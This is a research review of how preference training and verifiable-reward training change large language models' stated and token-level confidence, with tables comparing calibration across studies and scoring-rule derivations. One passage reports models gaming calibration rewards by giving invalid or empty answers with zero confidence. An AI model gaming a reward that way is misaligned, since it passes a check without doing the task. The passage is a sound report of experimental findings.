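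The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, grouped the options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and plotted the share of correct options in each group. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model was significantly worse calibrated. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. The report does not describe any attempt at temperature scaling. It also omits the details of the training, so readers cannot tell from the plots which stage worsened calibration.

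### Reward models that favour high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured verbalised confidence by asking models to rate how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 10. They compared Llama3-8B before and after PPO, and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, both models gave a wider range of ratings before preference training, and mostly ratings near the top of the scale afterwards.

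Leng and colleagues suspected the reward models of causing overconfidence. To test this, they used RewardBench, a dataset in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to the prompts asking for a confidence rating, then attached a random high rating (7 to 10) or low rating (0 to 3) to the answers. In one comparison, the reward model scored two copies of the same answer that differed only in the rating. It consistently gave the copy with the high rating a higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one.

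When the worse answer had a high confidence rating and the better answer had a low one, reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings. All the reward models tested were biased towards high ratings, though to varying degrees, and the bias was weaker without the added instruction. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely contain requests for confidence or answers that state it. A reward model trained on such data has little chance to learn that a high rating on a bad answer is a fault.

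### Two repairs to PPO

Their first fix, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The team took each pair of answers and attached a high and a low confidence rating to both the better and the worse answer. They then fine-tuned the reward model to give the better answer a higher score when its stated confidence was high, and the worse answer a higher score when its stated confidence was low.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares this score r̂ with a running average Δ of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

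r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Under PPO-C, an answer 1 point above the average gains another point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. For an answer 1 point below average, the adjustments are reversed. Neither repair requires knowing which answers are correct, because both treat the preferred or higher-scoring answer as the one that deserves confidence. PPO-C is not a proper scoring rule. Its adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, where s is the stated confidence, so the model does best by reporting 1 if its expected score is above average and 0 if it is below.

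The table shows the ECE of verbalised confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning. Standard PPO used ordinary prompts. In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence rating, but the reward model was still the original, biased one.

| Training | GSM8K | SciQ (science exams) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Object counting | Professional subjects in MMLU |
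|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.861 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.431 |
| Standard PPO | 0.884 | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.508 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.895 | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 0.803 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that standard PPO makes calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B the ECE fell on four of the six sets, mainly because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Calculated this way, average confidence rose on all six sets, but by less than 2 percentage points, because the SFT model was already very overconfident. For Mistral-7B, standard PPO raised the ECE on five of the six sets, but never by more than 0.02. So standard PPO did increase stated confidence,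 but supervised fine-tuning had left little room for it to rise.

The effect was larger when the prompts asked for confidence and the biased reward model could score the ratings. Llama3-8B's average confidence, calculated the same way, was then about 99% or higher on every set, including GSM8K, where it answered only 10% of questions correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, at or barely above chance. This result is the best evidence that the reward model's bias can carry over into the language model.

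Both repairs reduced the ECE on all six sets compared with standard PPO, and they had little effect on conversation quality. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, standard PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. But the repairs mostly lowered confidence without making it more informative. AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61. On GSM8K, the repaired models still expressed more than 90% confidence on average, though they got about one answer in nine right.

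A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on this point. Leng and colleagues further trained a DPO-trained Mistral-7B on the answers with ratings attached. When the model answered without reasoning, its AUROC rose on all six datasets, for example from 0.58 to 0.72 on SciQ. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data had already lowered it to 0.116, so about half of the reduction came from the data rather than the new objective.

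### Why asking can still work better

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about verbalised confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so they compared verbalised confidence with sampling confidence, which they estimated from 10 attempts at each question.

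For GPT-4, verbalised confidence had a lower ECE on all three sets: 0.024 against 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 against 0.219 on SciQ, and 0.350 against 0.445 on TruthfulQA. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often lowered ECE further. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell to 0.056. This method was based on the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before answering. Chain of thought did not improve the calibration of verbalised confidence.

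Tian and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Leng and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Leng and colleagues compared the same kind of confidence before and after preference training, while Tian and colleagues compared two kinds in models that had already been through it. Preference training can inflate both kinds and still leave the verbalised confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy. In a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities. The studies also used different prompts, with Leng and colleagues asking for only one answer and one rating.

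Verbalised confidence was sometimes worse than sampling confidence. When Claude 1 gave a single guess, its verbalised confidence was worse calibrated than its sampling confidence on SciQ and TruthfulQA. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than sampling confidence (0.071 compared with 0.151) but was less useful for deciding which answers to keep. It scored 0.79 on a measure of accuracy as one discards the least confident answers, while sampling confidence scored 0.87.

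### Sensitivity to rephrasing

A model's apparent confidence can also depend on how the user words a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (*Mapping from Meaning*, 2025) studied this by comparing the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the chat version, which was trained with RLHF. They collected 12 answers to each question, either all from one wording or divided among up to six paraphrases. They measured confidence by how closely the answers agreed in meaning, and evaluated this measure with AUROC, not ECE.

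| AUROC | Base, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely changed the base model's results but removed about half of the chat model's deficit on both sets of factual questions. This is probably because a sharpened model often repeats one answer to a given wording, so further samples add little information, while a new wording may produce a different answer. Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers came from differences between wordings. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, the share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model, compared with about 17% expected for a model unaffected by wording. The base model was therefore also sensitive to wording, though somewhat less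 than the chat model.

Sampling at a higher temperature also produces more varied answers. In tests on GPT-3.5, Cox and colleagues found that it improved AUROC but lowered accuracy, whereas paraphrasing improved AUROC without lowering accuracy. The temperature scaling that Kadavath and colleagues used does not affect accuracy because it changes only the reported confidence, not the answer.

### Does the early pattern still hold?

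The loss of calibration in token probabilities also appears in more recent open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU. It measured ECE over all four options of each question, first using the probabilities of the option letters and then asking the model for a percentage for each option in turn. The table gives the results for the instruct models in their usual chat format.

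| Model | Token ECE, base | Token ECE, instruct | Verbalised ECE, base | Verbalised ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Both kinds of confidence were worse calibrated in every instruct model than in its base version, although all six instruct models were more accurate. Token ECE rose by between 0.05 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.36 (Gemma 3 4B), and in each family it rose more in the smaller model. The chat format accounted for only a small part of the increase. Average token ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruct models without the chat format, and 0.22 with it.

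These comparisons test post-training as a whole, so they cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. In the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, calibration became significantly worse at the DPO stage, which is better evidence about preference training itself.

In these models, verbalised confidence was also much worse than token confidence, whereas Tian and colleagues found it better than confidence estimated by sampling. The test design explains at least part of the difference. Three of the four options are wrong, and a model that rates each one separately can give high confidence to several at once. The letter probabilities can't all be high, because they share a fixed total. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model gave. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore not a dependable remedy in every setting.

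Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruct models stated higher confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The gap averaged 18 percentage points across the six models on MMLU. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the ECE by 0.18 on average, with no retraining, though the improvement for Llama 3.1 70B was only 0.02 and not statistically significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a gap of 11 points.

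## Confidence after training on checkable answers

RLVR uses a correctness check instead of a reward model, so any overconfidence RLVR causes cannot come from a reward model's bias toward high confidence. But the check does not score confidence, and researchers often conclude that RLVR harms calibration.

The best tests of this claim compare copies of one starting model trained in different ways. In most of them, ECE falls on the kind of task the model was trained on, because accuracy rises. But confidence stays very high, and often differs little between right and wrong answers.

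### One base model, two rewards

Damani and colleagues at MIT trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both necessary paragraphs, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model often had to guess.

The team trained one copy of the model with RLVR and the other with its own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). An RLCR model answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. Its reward is the correctness reward minus a Brier penalty on that confidence. Both runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. The team also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division causes overconfidence when models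 learn to predict chance events.

The table gives results for verbalised confidence on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with both paragraphs needed to answer it. It also gives the average over six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
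| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and raised it on the other datasets. Training added about 7 points of confidence on all of them, but it added 23 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and almost none on the others. The base model's average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was already about 93%. The RLVR model gave close to 100% confidence for almost every answer, so its ECE was roughly its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets.

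The RLVR model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, but the base model's was only 0.54, so RLVR removed little information.

### How solid is the harm outside the training task?

The change in ECE varied widely between datasets. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, ECE rose from 0.49 to 0.61, partly because accuracy fell from 46.8% to 38.6%. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60. It hardly changed on TriviaQA (0.37 to 0.38) and fell slightly on GSM8K (0.22 to 0.20).

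How the team asked for confidence also matters. They asked the base model for it in the initial prompt. For the RLVR model, they waited until it had finished its answer, then added a sentence that led into a number from 0 to 100. When they instead gave the RLVR model the RLCR prompt, which includes an instruction to analyze uncertainty, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40, although the base model had a different prompt.

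Damani and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two other starting models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on the other datasets was 0.48 both before and after RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it went from 0.28 to 0.29. Qwen3-8B already answered 61% of the HotpotQA questions correctly before RLVR, which added less than 2 percentage points. Without a large gain in accuracy, its ECE on HotpotQA did not fall, going from 0.34 to 0.36.

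In *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary RL training "actively hurts" calibration. The first out-of-domain comparison supports this, but the large improvement on HotpotQA contradicts it, and the other two starting models show almost no harm outside the training task.

### The same experiment in mathematics

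The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, RLVR raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 72.9% and lowered ECE from 0.39 to 0.26. RLCR reached almost the same accuracy, 72.7%, with an ECE of 0.10. On five datasets from other fields, ECE was 0.45 for the base model, 0.49 after RLVR and 0.25 after RLCR.

A low ECE can be misleading. On GSM8K, the RLVR model solved 90.6% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.05, better than RLCR's 0.12. But its AUROC was 0.47, compared with 0.63 for RLCR, so its stated confidence would not have helped a user find the 9% of answers that were wrong.

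The uncertainty analyses that RLCR produced in mathematics were often generic. To improve them, the team first fine-tuned the base model on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RLCR. On mathematics, this gave an ECE of 0.08 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy in other fields fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

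### Why the Brier penalty need not reduce accuracy

Damani and colleagues prove that deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is never the best strategy under RLCR. Such an answer is perfectly calibrated, so adding a penalty for miscalibration could otherwise encourage it.

Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The correctness reward is worth p on average, and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first gives

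expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

By the first part of the theorem, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's probability of being correct, p. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns an expected 0.36 if the model states a confidence of 0.6, and only 0.20 if it states 1.

The second part is that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. If one candidate has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.3 chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

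Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under three designs. The log version adds the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
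| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

With the log score, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, while an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average. An honest answer earns more than the wrong one only when its chance of being right exceeds about 0.65.

The proof gives the general condition, which is that an honest model's expected reward must never fall as its confidence p rises. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and wrong. The expected reward changes at the rate λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0), so λ must be at least as large as the greatest possible value of S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). For the Brier score this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For the log score it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which has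 no upper limit as p approaches 0. No finite reward is therefore enough for every p, although a larger one narrows the range where the problem occurs. With a reward of 5, an answer certain to be wrong earns more than an honest attempt only if the attempt has less than about a 1.8% chance of being right.

The team tested the prediction with a guessing game. The model saw between zero and five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with confidence 0. With the log score, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer −1 almost every time, which gave it a perfect ECE and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

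The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, where the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, so the flaw in the log score doesn't always matter in practice. Removing the correctness reward did more damage. When the team trained the finished RLVR model on the Brier penalty alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

### The limits of RLCR

The theorem describes the best possible model, but it does not guarantee that training will find that model, or that a model that has learned to judge its own answers on one task can do so on another. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for RLVR. RLVR's constant high confidence happened to match its 91% accuracy on this dataset, while RLCR was too cautious. RLCR was still better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

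The team also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different ones. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, but were closer to it than RLVR's.

RLCR differs from RLVR in its reward and in its prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty. The reward matters more for calibration. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the RLVR model with the analysis prompt. Skipping the analysis also shortened RLCR's HotpotQA responses from 249 tokens to 113, close to RLVR's 92.

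A second model can also recover some of the information missing from RLVR's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier to read the RLVR model's solutions and predict whether they were right. In mathematics its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the RLVR model's own stated confidence and 0.67 for RLCR's. So the written solutions contained plenty of evidence about whether they were correct. Outside mathematics the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.55, below RLCR's 0.60. Using the classifier also means running two large models.

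RLCR's success also depends on the starting model. From Qwen3-8B, it lowered ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before further training, Qwen3-8B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces, so it could rarely reward low confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied RLCR to this model, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

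*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to train Qwen3-14B-Instruct with a Brier penalty. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that the penalty doesn't reliably work without further adjustment.

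### Supervised fine-tuning compared with GRPO

Damani and colleagues compared two rewards. Yaldiz and colleagues used token confidence to compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning. They started from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen had already trained these models to follow instructions and to reason, although Yaldiz and colleagues call them "base" models.

The team fine-tuned each model on 500 examples, either from CommonsenseQA or from an OpenAI content moderation dataset, where the task is to label a message safe or unsafe. They then tested it on more examples from the same dataset and on an unfamiliar dataset of the same type, either OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, or XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe".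 These are the results for the smallest model.

| Dataset | Accuracy at start | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, GRPO | ECE at start | ECE, SFT | ECE, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 78.8% | 79.2% | 86.2% | 0.190 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.2% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.122 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 74.9% | 76.0% | 79.8% | 0.230 | 0.119 | 0.202 |

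GRPO produced the more accurate model in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and supervised fine-tuning produced the better-calibrated one in all 12. GRPO still lowered ECE in every case, but did so by raising accuracy. Average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was between 97% and 99% before training, and GRPO raised it by about 1 point on average. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's average confidence on CommonsenseQA from about 97% to 76%.

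Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct label minimises cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, on the same token that Yaldiz and colleagues used to measure confidence, so in theory it should produce good calibration. But the SFT models gave their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the difference in calibration may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training objective.

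### A final token that copies the conclusion

Yaldiz and colleagues argue that the reasoning causes the problem. The decision token only repeats a conclusion the model has already written out, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right.

They tested this by taking cases where a model had chosen one option with near-certainty and replacing its reasoning with text that the model had written for a different question and that led to a different option. The decision changed to match the new text in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and the probability of the new decision was again close to 1. This is strong evidence that the token copies the conclusion of the reasoning.

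Yaldiz and colleagues also tested whether the starting models ever produced less confident decisions that reinforcement learning could favour. They sampled 64 responses to each question and found that the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses. They conclude that RLVR cannot improve calibration here because it has almost no calibrated responses to reinforce.

The same conclusion follows more simply from the reward. Even if half of the responses had ended in a cautious decision token, the correctness check would not have scored them higher for caution. Yaldiz and colleagues similarly point out in their appendix that if a model gave the correct option a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, each reward for a correct answer would push that probability higher.

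A reasoning model may still contain a usable sign of doubt. Repeated attempts at a question may reach different conclusions, which would lower sampling confidence even if every decision token had a probability near 1. The team did not measure sampling confidence.

### A repair at the decision token

Their fix trains the decision token with a cross-entropy loss, while GRPO still trains all the other tokens. If the decision was right, the target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option. If it was wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option, for example 0.2 each when there are five.

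The team chose equal probabilities instead of a stronger penalty because, if training made the chosen option less likely than the others, the model would start to output a different option from the one its reasoning supported.

The repair lowered GRPO's ECE in all 12 cases, by 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.160, and accuracy stayed at 73.7%. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on the same dataset. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning were usually still better calibrated, but on OpenBookQA the repaired 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had an ECE of about 0.02, less than half that of their supervised fine-tuned counterparts.

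The repair is unlikely to remove overconfidence completely because its targets are slightly too high. If the model has a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two options, the target for its chosen option is 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%, so the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.8. With five options and the same chance of being right, the loss is lowest at 0.68.

Correcting confidence after training can also work well. Isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to map each confidence level to an observed accuracy, lowered the ECE of the smallest GRPO model on the moderation data from 0.122 to 0.048. The repair alone lowered it to 0.087, and the two together to 0.034.

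The study's main weakness is that its starting models were already extremely overconfident. GRPO did not fix this, but the study cannot show whether GRPO would make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that it would but did not test this.

### Other comparisons with a fixed starting model

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, started with a model whose confidence had more room to rise. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

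| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Token ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Verbalised ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Verbalised AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Accuracy rose by 11 points, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both token and verbalised confidence. But both became less useful for finding errors, though token confidence remained much more informative. Damani and colleagues found the same contrast on HotpotQA.

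Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RLVR degrades calibration. They rely on a measure that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. After GRPO, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for verbalised confidence. Under the paper's formula, the measure cannot exceed ECE, but the 0.362 for token confidence does, so it is unclear how they calculated it. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm. Their paper also proposes one of several later methods that train accuracy and confidence separately.

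In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label or, for open questions, to "Yes" when they asked it whether its answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
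| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The results do not support the abstract's claim that GRPO "degraded confidence reliability", since ECE fell slightly and AUROC was almost unchanged. The abstract makes the same claim about DPO, which improved ECE but worsened AUROC. As in the experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, only supervised fine-tuning improved calibration substantially, and in both studies it trained the tokens that supplied the confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have caused most of the possible damage beforehand. The DPO run used data from the seven tasks instead of people's general preferences, so it is better evidence about the algorithm than about human feedback.

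Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruct versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The instruct versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The researchers attribute the increase to supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Because the comparison covers post-training as a whole, it does not show whether RLVR has a separate effect.

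## Whether accuracy and calibration can be trained together

According to RLCR's theorem, the best possible model is calibrated without losing any accuracy, but a real training run can fall short of this. The optimisation algorithm can distort the reward, learning accuracy can interfere with learning calibration, and a model that starts out stating only high confidence may rarely try lower values. Several methods from 2026 reduce these problems, but their gains often shrink on unfamiliar kinds of question.

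### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* tests reinforcement learning on outcomes that are partly random, such as the result of an experiment. The model states the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question will be "yes". Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

Bereket and Leskovec began with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". Their minimal model only picked one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from an experiment in which biologists suppressed about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. The model had to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

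| Algorithm | Simulated data, ECE | Simulated data, AUROC | Gene data, ECE | Gene data, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts and does not divide the difference by anything. Only standard GRPO failed. On the simulated data, it ended up predicting 0.99 for every category whose true chance was above a half and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy was almost the same under all four algorithms, at 75% on the simulated data and 67% to 68% on the gene data, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

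A small example shows why the division causes it. Suppose that the true chance of a "yes" is 70%, and that half of the predictions in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. GRPO scores the whole group against the same outcome. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.126 above the group's average after a "yes" and 0.549 below it after a "no". The average advantage of the 0.9 prediction is therefore 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549, or about −0.08, so training should move the model towards 0.7.

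The standard deviation of the scores is also 0.126 after a "yes" and 0.549 after a "no". Dividing by it turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, and the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training now favours 0.9, because the division has hidden that 0.9 loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. By the same arithmetic 0.99 beats 0.9, so training pushes the predictions towards 1.

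For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of a prediction p̂ when the true chance is p:

p × [r(p̂, yes) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) × [r(p̂, no) − μ₀] / σ₀

Here r is the score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores under each outcome. When the predictions are spread evenly over the scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and dividing by them introduces no bias. Once the predictions cluster above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The predictions then move higher, and the gap between σ₀ and σ₁ grows. The calculated advantages show the same bias with a Brier reward.

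Ordinary RLVR does not require the model to state a probability, so this result does not explain the overconfidence of models trained with it. The result matters when the reward scores a stated probability, as in RLCR.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They show that, with large groups, the division changes the training target from the true probability q(k) of each outcome k to q(k)/σₖ, rescaled to add up to 1 (leaving out a tiny constant). Here σₖ is the spread of the scores if k happens.

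Overconfidence is therefore only one possible form of the distortion. For example, if the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and scores vary twice as much under the first outcome as under the others, the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%. This distribution is flatter and makes the second outcome the most likely.

In their experiments, the division only made forecasts overconfident. They trained one model with the division and one without, using the logarithmic score as the reward. The Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 for several outcomes and is better when lower, was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

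### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of algorithm. Training can raise accuracy by making a model's correct responses to a given question more likely, and it can reduce overconfidence by making confident responses less likely. If the correct responses also tend to be the more confident ones, raising accuracy this way also raises average confidence, and reducing overconfidence this way lowers accuracy.

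They express this as the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when the gradients point in conflicting directions:

−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

The calibration loss ℓ measures the gap between average confidence c and accuracy. In an overconfident model the loss grows with confidence, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. The covariance is positive by assumption, which makes the product negative.

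The proof is incomplete because it holds accuracy fixed when deriving how the calibration loss changes. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct with 90% confidence and half are wrong with 70% confidence. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%, a gap of 30 points. If training raises the correct share to 60%, average confidence rises to 82% but the gap falls to 22 points, so calibration improves along with accuracy.

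With a squared-error loss, counting this effect changes the inner product to

2(c − accuracy) × [Var(correctness) − Cov(correctness, confidence)]

This quantity cannot be negative for an overconfident model, because confidence lies between 0 and 1 and its covariance with correctness is therefore at most the variance of correctness. So the derivation does not show that accuracy and calibration conflict in general.

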